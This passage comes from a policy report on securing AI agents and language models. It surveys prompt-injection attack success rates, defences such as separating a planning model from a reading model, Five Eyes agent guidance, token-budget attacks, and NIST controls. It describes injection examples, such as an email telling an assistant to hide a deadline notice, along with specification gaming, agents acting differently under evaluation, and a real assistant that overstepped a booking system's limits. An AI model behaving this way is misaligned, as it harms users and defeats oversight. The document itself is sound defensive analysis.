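The three teams used different attacks and definitions of success, so their results don't support ranking models across tests. An average can also hide large differences between categories. At most 5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in each of four categories, so the rate must have been much higher elsewhere to average 10.7%. Most attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions failed, but every attempt to make it falsify the document succeeded, which is probably the most serious failure for a compliance record.

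A model that resists an attack may keep the user's data safe but still fail to finish the user's work. In *INFUSE*, attackers compromised only 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but the model's score for useful work fell from 75.0 to 52.6 under attack.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested marking outside text as data, the defence most like a parameterised query, against attacks that tamper with the task the user set. Marking reduced the attacks' success rate only a little, from 20.6% to 18.6% on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Sonnet 4.5, and made practically no difference on Kimi K2.5. It did not reduce the number of tasks completed, so developers may as well use it, but a parameterised query that failed this often would be useless.

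### Removing the class one level up

A developer who can't make the model safe can still limit the damage it can do. Suppose a travel assistant reads a hotel's web page, and the software around the model then blocks all payments for the rest of the conversation. No wording on the page can then cause a payment. The block is ordinary code, which an engineer can review and test. It prevents payments triggered by web pages, which are a narrower class of attack than prompt injection.

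David C recommends safeguards of this kind, and repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search a company's files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Vassilev and colleagues mention that a developer can also use several models with different permissions, or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

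One of the first detailed designs came from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find the latest email from Anna, extract the address, send the report there".
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it send anything.
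3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before using a tool.

The email can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without access to the email. In AgentDojo, this system completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for a guarantee, although the tasks were simulated and the guarantee depends on how good the written rules are. The second model can still return a false answer. If a user only wants a summary of a contract, a sentence hidden in the contract may change the summary even though no tool is involved.

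Attacks that stay within the agent's normal job are harder to block. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message tells the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary. An email assistant may well need permission to mark messages as read, but under the strict rule it would lose that permission as soon as it opened a stranger's message, making it less useful. The developer could ask the user to approve each change, but a user who has to approve 60 changes a day may soon stop reading them.

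How much usefulness a language model loses without its tools therefore depends on its job. A help-desk assistant that explains how to connect a printer would lose almost none, while an agent that customers buy to act on incoming mail could lose much of its value. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless called for defences in the design of the whole system, because training individual models hadn't been enough. Their paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who have good reason to want a fix within the model itself.

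The best available answer to prompt injection is careful engineering of the ordinary software around the model, which partly supports CISA's argument that AI is software. But the company that trained the model doesn't know which tools a customer will connect to it, so the work of designing the limits shifts to the system producer, who can't expect the model to arrive secure by design.

In January 2026 CAISI asked industry and researchers where existing cybersecurity methods might fall short for agents. It separated flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, from risks that arise when a model's output controls other programs. Some of these risks exist even without an attacker, because a model may pursue the wrong goal on its own. Limits on the model's tools would help whether or not there is an attacker.

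### Passing a test once proves little

A second difference is that an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice, so a single test can't confirm a fix the way it usually can for SQL injection.

The NIST centre tested this by trying each of five hijacking tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, an attacker would almost never fail 25 times in a row, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time. A buyer would want to know which ones, but the average doesn't show this.

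Attackers can't count on a successful attack working again either. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. But a company whose agent reads thousands of messages is still at risk, because sending many emails costs almost nothing. If each malicious email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate in the competition, someone who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough illustration, since real attempts aren't independent and most attackers know less than the contestants did.

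Even the number of successful attacks can depend on the method of judging them. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, two methods applied to the same runs gave similar counts of complete successes (819 and 772) but very different counts of partial successes (298 and 1,060). A contract that limits successful attacks should therefore specify the attacks, the number of attempts and who decides what counts as a success.

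### No patch and no obvious number

The last mismatch appears when a developer tries to fix a reported flaw, because a model has no particular line of code to patch. The developer can retrain the model to resist the reported attack, but a new version of the attack may still work. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks succeeded against it 81% of the time.

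More training examples don't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, so a developer who counts examples can overestimate how many different attacks it includes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that outsiders also can't easily check the result by inspecting the weights.

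This makes CVE numbers hard to assign. The CVE system generally gives a separate number to each flaw that a maker can fix independently. That works for a missing login check, but it is less clear what counts as one flaw in a model. In the competition, one contestant used a single template to tell the agent it was inside a simulation, in 63 nearly identical attacks. The attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This could count as one flaw in how developers train models, one flaw in each of the nine models or, absurdly, 63 flaws. No settled rules exist for choosing between the first two, and a customer couldn't learn from either count which version is safe.

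NIST's taxonomy has its own identifiers, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. They refer to kinds of attack, so they are closer to MITRE's list of weakness types than to CVE. A company could use them to record what its testers tried, but not to tell customers that they need an update.

It is easier to assign a vulnerability number to a flaw in the software around the model than to one in the model itself. If a web page tricks a travel assistant into making payments, and the developer releases an update that blocks them, customers can install it, although the model may be just as easy to fool as before.

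## What do the agencies ask of those who deploy language models and agents?

The agencies ask organisations to protect the systems a model runs on, give agents as little access as possible, keep a person in charge of anything hard to undo, and start with tasks where a mistake would do little harm. NIST has been turning similar advice into controls that an assessor can check, although its AI versions were still drafts in early 2026. Under secure by design, the maker would do much of this work. The agencies have good reasons to give customers some of it, but not all.

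### Running somebody else's model

The main early advice was NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It expands on the last two stages of the November 2023 guidelines, deployment and operation, for organisations that install another company's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. NSA (2024) intended it for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The agencies excluded organisations that only use an AI system somebody else runs, such as a company whose staff use a chatbot over the internet.

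Much of the agencies' advice would suit any important server. The person responsible for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the AI system, so that the data science team doesn't run it on its own. Administrators should log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Staff should run the model in an isolated environment, encrypt its files, and be able to disconnect it quickly in an emergency.

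The agencies also make recommendations about the model itself. Before running a downloaded model on its main network, an organisation should inspect it in a separate, secure zone and scan it for malicious code, using AI-specific scanners "if and when available". It should keep a protected copy and a hash of each release, so that it can go back to an unaltered version that worked. When it installs a new version, it should repeat its full set of tests for accuracy, performance and security.

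The agencies were especially concerned about theft of the model weights. They recommended requiring two authorised people to act together to access the weights, and storing the weights in a separate vault or a specialised security device. These precautions are worth taking only if the weights are secret.

The 2024 guidance mentions prompt injection only as an example of the bad input that an organisation should filter out. Prompt injection has since become a central problem, but most systems in 2024 had less power to act than today's agents.

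The agencies also told deployers to require a threat model from the model's primary developer, put their security needs into the contract, examine the developer's list of data sources if one exists, and prefer products that are secure by design. A customer needs bargaining power to insist on all of this.

### Five kinds of risk from agents

On 1 May 2026 CISA, NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published a 30-page guide to AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance between these four countries and the United States. The agencies sorted the risks into five categories and illustrated each with an invented scenario.

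The agencies put privilege first, because an agent can only do as much damage as its access allows. In their scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the first day. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments as the agent. These actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the audit log, so nobody notices for some time. The agencies also warn about stolen identities. Agents log in to other systems with secret keys, and an attacker who steals a key shared by ten agents can pose as any of them.

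Design and configuration risks come from how a system is set up. For example, a customer-support agent might check its permissions only at startup and rely on that result all day. If an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the company never reviewed properly, the agent may keep using permissions it should have had to request each time. If there are no barriers between agents, the attacker can then move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

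The third category, behaviour, covers agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because installing them requires a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming. The agencies also warned that an agent may behave differently during evaluation, or hide a vulnerability it has found.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real case from August, in which an Australian user's AI assistant altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The user got the booking but hadn't approved the method. No attacker was involved, so a filter for malicious instructions would not have helped. An ordinary access check, which the booking system's maker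 should have built in, could have prevented the harm by stopping one customer's software from changing another customer's place.

The agencies' example of a behaviour risk fits its category less well. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't an administrator. This is a privilege problem, since the agent did exactly what it was told. The categories overlap, so an organisation shouldn't spend much time deciding which one a risk belongs to.

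Structural risks arise when several agents and tools depend on one another. In one scenario, a small flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false answers, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The agencies noted that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, and choose persuasively described ones more often. An attacker may therefore get agents to choose a malicious tool by describing it persuasively or giving it nearly the same name as a trusted one.

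Accountability is the last category. If one agent plans a payment, another looks up the account and a third sends the money to the wrong place, it may be hard to tell which one made the error. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the error. Logs may not show the cause either, because they can be enormous, repetitive and scattered across several systems.

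### What to do at each stage

The agencies grouped their advice under four stages and stated which readers each part was for. They recommended 108 practices, by a count of the bullet points.

| Stage | Main readers | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity. Build in points where a person can approve, interrupt or reverse its work. |
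| Development | Developers and vendors | 34 | Test agents with different tools and degrees of freedom. Allow only approved tools, and describe them in neutral language. |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | 23 | Increase access gradually. Make the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | 37 | Watch what agents do as well as what they write. Issue credentials for risky actions only when needed. |

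At the design stage, developers should rank the agent's sources of instructions, so that the user's instructions take priority over a web page's. They should also divide the work between agents, such as a "Reader" that collects information and an "Actuator" that carries out actions, in the guide's terms. Splitting the roles helps if the Reader has no dangerous tools and the Actuator doesn't automatically follow whatever the Reader passes on.

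For the development stage, the agencies recommended filters that look for malicious instructions, and correctly said that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. An agent should never be able to raise its own privileges. More serious actions should need more approval. Several agents might have to agree on a moderately risky step, while a high-stakes one would also need a person's approval. Agreement between agents is weaker protection than it sounds, because the same attack may work on all agents built on the same model.

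The agencies ask organisations that deploy agents to write explicit rules about what an agent must not do and to enforce them where the agent can't override them. Organisations should also settle who is legally accountable and practise responding to a compromised agent. They should prevent agents from writing to the logs, which would have stopped the agent in the firewall scenario.

Once the agent is running, the organisation should have a person approve any action that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because the agent might not ask for it if left to decide. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring, alerts, and a way to halt an agent.

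Monitoring is probably the hardest part for a customer. The agencies wanted operators to record prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, but they warned that agents can work faster than people can watch them. They suggested using automated analysis and having other agents check the work. Those agents need monitoring too, and a small organisation may not have anyone who can interpret the alerts.

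The agencies recommended regularly testing agents with attacks and using continuous evaluation to decide when an agent can have more freedom. But they acknowledged that existing evaluations can be sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, with gaps that could make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation should still test, since a failed test is informative, but it should be much more cautious about treating a pass as grounds for giving an agent new powers.

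### How long to stay with low-risk tasks

The agencies' most important advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all. If nobody reads a weekly report, for example, it is safer to stop producing it than to automate it.

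The agencies are less clear about whether organisations should limit agents to low-risk tasks permanently or only at first. In the introduction, they wrote that organisations should "only" use agents for such tasks. In the conclusion, they recommended starting with these tasks, and in the sections between, they explained how to increase an agent's autonomy and approve high-stakes actions. CDO Magazine interpreted the advice as a starting point for organisations as they scale up.

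The agencies are best read as asking organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks until they have good evidence that an agent can safely do more. They wrote that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They did not say how to tell when that point has been reached. They also noted that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, so some organisations were using agents for more than low-risk tasks before the guide came out.

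CISA and its partners had given separate advice to operators of physical systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Release Guidance on Securing AI-Integrated OT*, the advice set out four principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. Operators should understand AI, assess whether it suits the job, establish governance, and keep people overseeing it. A wrong command to this equipment may need to be corrected immediately.

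Whether a task is "low-risk" also depends on what else the agent can access. Sorting a newsletter inbox is not low-risk if the agent's account can also open personnel files. An organisation should therefore judge an agent by the worst it could do with its access, as well as by its intended job.

### Attacks on an AI budget

In October 2026, CISA and the other four countries' cyber agencies published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*, which addresses a newer dependency, AI tokens. Language models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) explains that the bill depends on what the customer sends, what the model writes back, and how much the supplier can reuse from earlier prompts. This makes costs harder to predict than a fixed price per employee.

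Agents make the problem worse because they often reprocess earlier material at each step. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its record at every step and sends the whole record to the model each time. After 20 steps it has sent 210,000 tokens, although the record contains only 20,000. Doubling the number of steps to 40 roughly quadruples the total, to 820,000. Reusing stored text can reduce the price, but an agent stuck in a loop can still run up a large bill.

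ExecutiveGov describes two attacks that exploit this. In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's token allowance or triggers its rate limits, for example by sending automated questions to a public chatbot, so that legitimate users can't get answers. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker runs up the organisation's bill by sending complicated requests or making the model process its own output repeatedly.

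A single spending limit can turn an attack that runs up the bill into one that shuts users out. If a city caps its AI budget at $500 a day and an attacker reaches the cap by noon, the city loses no more money that day, but its staff can't use the system for the afternoon.

The agencies divide uses of language models into three tiers. The top tier is cyber defence and incident response, which have reserved capacity. The middle tier is core work such as compliance and policy analysis, which the organisation monitors. The bottom tier is routine work such as drafting emails, which the organisation can slow down when demand is high. With separate limits, an attack on a city's public chatbot wouldn't stop the city's security team from investigating it. The agencies acknowledged that reserved capacity costs extra.

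The agencies also recommended sending token counts to the system that collects other security alerts, because a sudden rise might mean that someone is using the model to steal data. Organisations should understand the pricing before they sign a contract, use smaller models for simple jobs, and spread work over several suppliers. Using several suppliers protects against an outage, but it also gives the organisation more contracts to check and more places to send its data. Operators of critical infrastructure should be able to keep operating manually during an outage.

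Saving tokens can also weaken security. Tracey Hannan-Jones, a consultant quoted in ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks*, warned that shorter prompts may leave out security instructions and data-handling rules. Strict token limits may also push employees towards unapproved AI services. An organisation should therefore start by cutting waste, such as forgotten agents still running in the background.

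### From advice to controls

The joint guides give advice that an organisation can follow in many ways. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, which are safeguards that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check, such as reviewing who has access to a system. The catalogue contains about a thousand controls and enhancements (optional additions that strengthen a control) in 20 families. Many have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it will conduct a review.

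No organisation needs every control in the catalogue. NIST publishes starting sets, called baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay then adapts the controls to a particular technology or setting. It can add controls, remove ones that don't apply, fill in blanks and explain what a general rule means in that setting. The organisation keeps one catalogue for all its systems, which fits the agencies' view that AI security belongs within ordinary cybersecurity.

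NIST's control on least privilege, AC-6, for example, allows "only authorized accesses for users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" that their assigned tasks require. An assistant that reads email is a process acting on behalf of a user, so the control already applies to it. But AC-6 doesn't specify what an administrator should do when the assistant opens a message from a stranger. The right-hand column below, which is not NIST's text, illustrates how an overlay could fill that gap.

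| Part of AC-6 | What NIST's catalogue requires | Possible adaptation for an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Main control | Allow only the access that assigned tasks require. | The assistant may read one employee's inbox and save drafts. It can't send or delete messages, download programs or open other inboxes. |
| Enhancement 7 | Review privileges at an interval the organisation chooses. | Review them every 90 days, and whenever someone connects a new tool. |
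| Enhancement 8 | Stop chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it. | The assistant never has more access than its employee. After it opens an outside message, it loses access to shared files until the employee starts a new task. |
| Enhancement 9 | Log the use of privileged functions. | Record every attempt to use a blocked tool, and which message the assistant had just read, in a log it can't change. |

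The Five Eyes agencies gave two examples of what can go wrong with such an assistant: a phishing email that persuades an agent to download malware, and an assistant with permission to alter any inbox. The adapted control addresses both because the assistant can't download anything and has only one inbox. A message can still mislead the assistant into giving the employee a false summary. An assessor can check all four rows, though, without judging how easily the model is fooled.

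NIST proposed a set of AI overlays in a concept paper in August 2025, covering five use cases:

- using and adapting generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, such as whether to approve a loan;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- developing AI systems, where the controls draw on the practices in SP 800-218A.

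Four of the five overlays are for users of AI and one is for developers. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked for comments. The outline was then a discussion draft, so an organisation could use it to plan but not to claim to meet a finished standard.

The Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The framework is a general list of security outcomes that many organisations use to plan their work. A security manager might use the profile to decide that controlling agents' access is this year's priority, then use an overlay to choose the controls. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with a fuller public draft to follow.

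NIST's centre for testing AI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative is a programme of work and doesn't yet set requirements for deployers. The centre wants industry to lead in writing standards for agents, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and promotes research on their security and identity. A separate NIST concept paper that month looked at how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. That work could make it much easier to follow the Five Eyes advice to give every agent its own identity. Customers can do this only if the agents and the systems they log in to support it, and with a common standard each customer would not have to invent a method.

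On 16 October 2026 NIST's centre, NSA and CISA also issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

### Has the burden moved back to the customer?

The 2026 guide to agents looks a lot like the hardening guides that CISA and its partners criticised in 2023, except that governments wrote it instead of manufacturers. Of its 108 practices, 60 are in the two stages addressed mainly to vendors and operators. That figure overstates how much work has shifted from makers to those who deploy agents, because a vendor may also be a maker and some practices repeat others. A customer who followed the whole list would still have a lot to do.

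The agencies still listed secure by design among the proven principles that organisations should apply to AI, and made developers responsible for building in identities, limits and human control. They advised customers to consult the sections for developers when choosing a product, so buyers could use them as a list of questions. When CISA released the guide, its acting director, Nick Andersen, encouraged developers, vendors and operators to read it.

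The agencies gave three reasons for asking so much of operators. An agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and the organisation that deploys it usually grants those privileges. AI systems are IT systems, so the organisation should manage them with the access rules, monitoring and incident plans it already has. Since the standards and security tools for agents are immature, customers can't yet assume that a product will behave safely.

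The argument about privileges is convincing. The maker of an email assistant can't set them in advance for thousands of companies, because only the customer knows that the finance director's inbox contains merger plans, or which employee can approve a payment.

The immaturity of safeguards is a weaker reason for putting the burden on customers. It explains why customers should be cautious, but it is also a reason for vendors to sell less powerful products until the safeguards improve. The agencies advised customers to use agents only for low-risk tasks but did not ask vendors to stop selling them for riskier ones, so customers have to turn down those uses even when vendors promote them.

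Customers also cannot meet some of the demands. In an appendix on what to do before adopting agents, the agencies recommended using only components that the system's owner "fully understands". Elsewhere they described agents' decisions as opaque and warned that even the creators of complex models may not foresee how the models will behave. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out language models. A more realistic rule would be to understand what the surrounding software allows the model to do.

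It would be fairer for makers to do the work that can be done once for all customers. A maker can ship an agent that checks its permissions at every request, asks before deleting anything, keeps a log it can't alter and stops at a spending limit. Each customer can then decide which inboxes the agent may open, who approves its actions and how the office will manage without it. Spending limits are a clear case, because a supplier that charges by the token already counts them. It could set a modest limit by default and warn customers before they raise it, following the "loosening guide" approach that CISA and its partners proposed in 2023.

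## Does the guidance cover code that language models write?

The guidance covers code that language models write, but treats it like any other code. NIST expects a company to check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it, whether a person or a model wrote it. That rule is sound, but it assumes that someone has time to check. Models have also become good at finding flaws in existing code, which could help software makers prevent flaws or could leave them and their customers with more patches than they can handle.

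### One tool, thousands of products

A coding assistant is a language model that writes or changes programs on request. Some only suggest the next few lines, while others work as agents that edit many files and run the tests.

Coding assistants learn from existing code, which contains plenty of old mistakes. If a programmer asks for a page that finds patients by surname, the assistant may write one that is open to SQL injection. The page works, so the programmer may not notice the flaw. An assistant with thousands of customers could put the same flaw into many of their products.

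If the maker of a coding assistant trained it to use parameterised queries unless told otherwise, even programmers who had never heard of SQL injection would avoid it. This would apply the secure-by-default principle to a programming tool, and it would reach small companies that never read guidance from CISA or NIST.

### What NIST, CISA and industry ask for

NIST addresses AI-generated code most clearly in one sentence on the scope of SP 800-218A, its supplement on AI development. Booth and colleagues wrote that the practices don't distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because they assumed that all source code should be evaluated before use. A company therefore can't excuse a flaw by saying that a model wrote it. But the sentence doesn't specify how much checking is enough when a model can write code much faster than a person.

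NIST doesn't mention AI-written code in its slides summarising the changes in the December 2025 draft of SSDF version 1.2.

Some of the draft's general advice still applies to code that language models write. Booth and colleagues suggest assessing the security of each development tool, which would include a coding assistant. They also suggest giving each project's code an owner who approves other people's changes, and tracing every change to an individual account. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the record will show her name on code she may never have read. A company would do better to give the agent its own account and name a person who is responsible for its work.

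CISA's position follows from its first principle, that a manufacturer should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes. If a faulty query leaks a clinic's records, the harm to the clinic is the same whether a person or a model wrote the query.

CIS and SAFECode's guide to assessing software security is more explicit. Lipner (2026) explains in *Secure by Design v1.1* that the first edition, from autumn 2025, had only general advice on AI. Nine months later, AI had changed how flaws are found and fixed so much that the two groups thought they should say more. The July 2026 edition asks companies to put AI-generated code through the same testing, review and validation as human-written software. CIS's *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice* also warns against treating a model's output as inherently secure.

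NIST has the same rule, but the guide's emphasis on records makes compliance easier to check. A buyer could ask for separate test results and code-scanning output for code that a model wrote, to see whether the company checked it as carefully as the rest of its code.

### How secure is the code?

Academic tests from 2025 give good reason not to trust a model's code just because it works. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The 392 tasks combined 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers tested whether each program worked, then attacked it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct program 62% of the time. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's correct programs.

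The result is fairly convincing because a successful attack shows that a flaw is real, whereas a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns can raise false alarms. The researchers are more likely to have missed flaws than to have reported false ones, because a program that survived their attacks may have had flaws they didn't try to exploit.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. "Vibe coding" means letting a model write software with little supervision. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. Giving agents hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

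The researchers chose requests that had led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so the original programmers had failed every one. The results therefore don't mean that the agent was worse than a human programmer. They show that agents often fail where people have failed, but not how often either would fail in ordinary work.

Experiments that directly compare people coding with and without an assistant are older, and their results differ. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 47 participants an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. Those participants wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) had 58 people write a shopping-list program in C and found that those with an assistant made critical security mistakes at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Both experiments were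 small, and the assistants were primitive by 2026 standards.

The 2025 figures are also out of date for current products, since o1 came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and newer models may well write safer code. A company choosing an assistant now should run similar tests on the current version, in the languages its programmers use. It should count the programs that both work and resist attack, because in both studies, testing only whether the code worked would have missed most of the flaws.

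### Can anyone still read it all?

Suppose a team of ten programmers writes 1,000 lines of code a day and reviews it at 200 lines an hour. Review takes five of the team's 80 working hours. If coding assistants raise output to 5,000 lines, review takes 25 hours. At 20,000 lines it would take 100 hours, more than the whole team works in a day, so the team would have to write less code, read it less carefully or check it some other way.

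Sonar's *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI* argues that automated workflows routinely exceed what people can review. Sonar wants NIST to require automated checks independent of the model, because a model can't reliably certify its own output. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it would profit from such a rule. It also cites the 750 billion lines of code it analyses daily for seven million developers. That is about 107,000 lines per developer per day, far more than anyone writes even with an assistant, so most of the total must come from rechecking existing code. The figure therefore gives almost no indication of how much code models produce.

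There is still a good argument for independent checks. A model that writes a dangerous query may also fail to flag it in review. A scanner with fixed rules makes different mistakes and gives the same result every time it checks the same code.

NIST's wording allows this. Its supplement calls for evaluating the code but doesn't require a person to read every line, and the SSDF encourages automation throughout. Booth and colleagues also suggest adopting languages and language features that eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, which is probably the best way to deal with the shortage of reviewers. If a team's build system rejects any database command assembled from a visitor's text, nobody has to look for that mistake in 20,000 lines of code. A memory-safe language likewise removes the need to check for most memory errors.

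Not every flaw has such a remedy. A scanner can't easily tell that a nurse should see only her own ward's patients, because that rule comes from the hospital, not the programming language. The team could spend its limited review time on rules like this and on code that handles logins, payments or private data. "The same review" would then mean the same level of assurance, even though people read a smaller share of the lines. Neither NIST nor CIS and SAFECode describe it that way, and a company that reads their rule literally may end up with reviewers approving code they have barely looked at.

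### Machines that find old flaws

Models can also read code that people wrote long ago. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month under Project Glasswing, a coalition of companies with early access to the model. According to Anthropic, some had gone unnoticed for decades. A defender can't tell from the number alone how many of the flaws an attacker could use, or how many anyone has fixed.

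GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by Congress's audit office, is more cautious. It draws on a review of research, interviews with specialists and a multi-day meeting of experts, and concludes that generative AI can help defenders find vulnerabilities in source code and quickly search large amounts of network data. But there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good it is at attack or defence. It is therefore well established that these tools find real flaws, but much less clear which tool finds the most or what it misses.

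Attackers also benefit from AI. In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, so secure default settings could have stopped much of the attack.

GAO listed 16 options for policymakers, including validating the output of AI security tools before and during use, and requiring a person to authorise consequential actions. It didn't recommend any particular option.

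### Gold Eagle

The federal government's main response to the many newly found flaws is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, and the White House (2026) launched it on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that choose to take part. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, nobody has to report anything to it.

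CISA's main role is to sort the reports. Several researchers using similar models may find the same flaw, and some reports may describe flaws that don't exist. Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, the system CISA uses to coordinate with the makers of affected software before a flaw becomes public. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and analysts at its CERT Coordination Center handle the cases. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to private efforts.

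A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked experts about it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure company Luta Security, saw value in checking reports and sending fixes to everyone affected, if the government does it well. But she thought the centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a single database of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target". The government's plan to coordinate scanning would affect only those who join, since other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like.

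Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was somewhat outdated because organisations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He thought the government could help most by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. He said Congress had given CISA this job, and the government should restore CISA's staff and relationships instead. Several experts also doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to lead, although big banks were among the first users of Mythos.

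Some of these critics have a stake. Chainguard runs its own coordination project, Athena, and Stamos works in the private sector he praised. Their practical objections are still hard to dismiss, particularly Moussouris's point about analysts, because finding flaws faster achieves little if the reports sit in a queue. She also urged the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. The effect of CISA's secure-by-design pledge was hard to measure for the same reason.

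Companies may also have had a legal reason to hesitate. National Law Review noted at the launch that the main legal protections for sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. Those protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the abbreviation "CISA" with the agency.

### Prevention or faster patching?

Language models could make secure-by-design development much more affordable by lowering the cost of finding flaws. A company could have a model search its whole product before release and replace every query open to SQL injection, so customers would never have to install a patch for those flaws. Models might also lower the cost of rewriting old C programs in a memory-safe language, though someone would have to check that the new program behaved like the old one and had no new flaws.

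On a pessimistic view, most flaws will be found after the software is sold. Each will then have to be reported and patched, and thousands of customers will have to install the patch. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. It also cites a March estimate from the security company Mandiant that patches arrived seven days after the attacks on average. Installing patches faster helps, but it can't protect customers before a patch is available.

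Zabierek and Lord, who used to lead CISA's secure-by-design campaign, point out that the flaws AI is finding belong to the same classes that topped vulnerability lists 20 years ago. They attribute the large number of flaws to "decades of deferred decisions", so a company that only patches each one would still be deferring those decisions.

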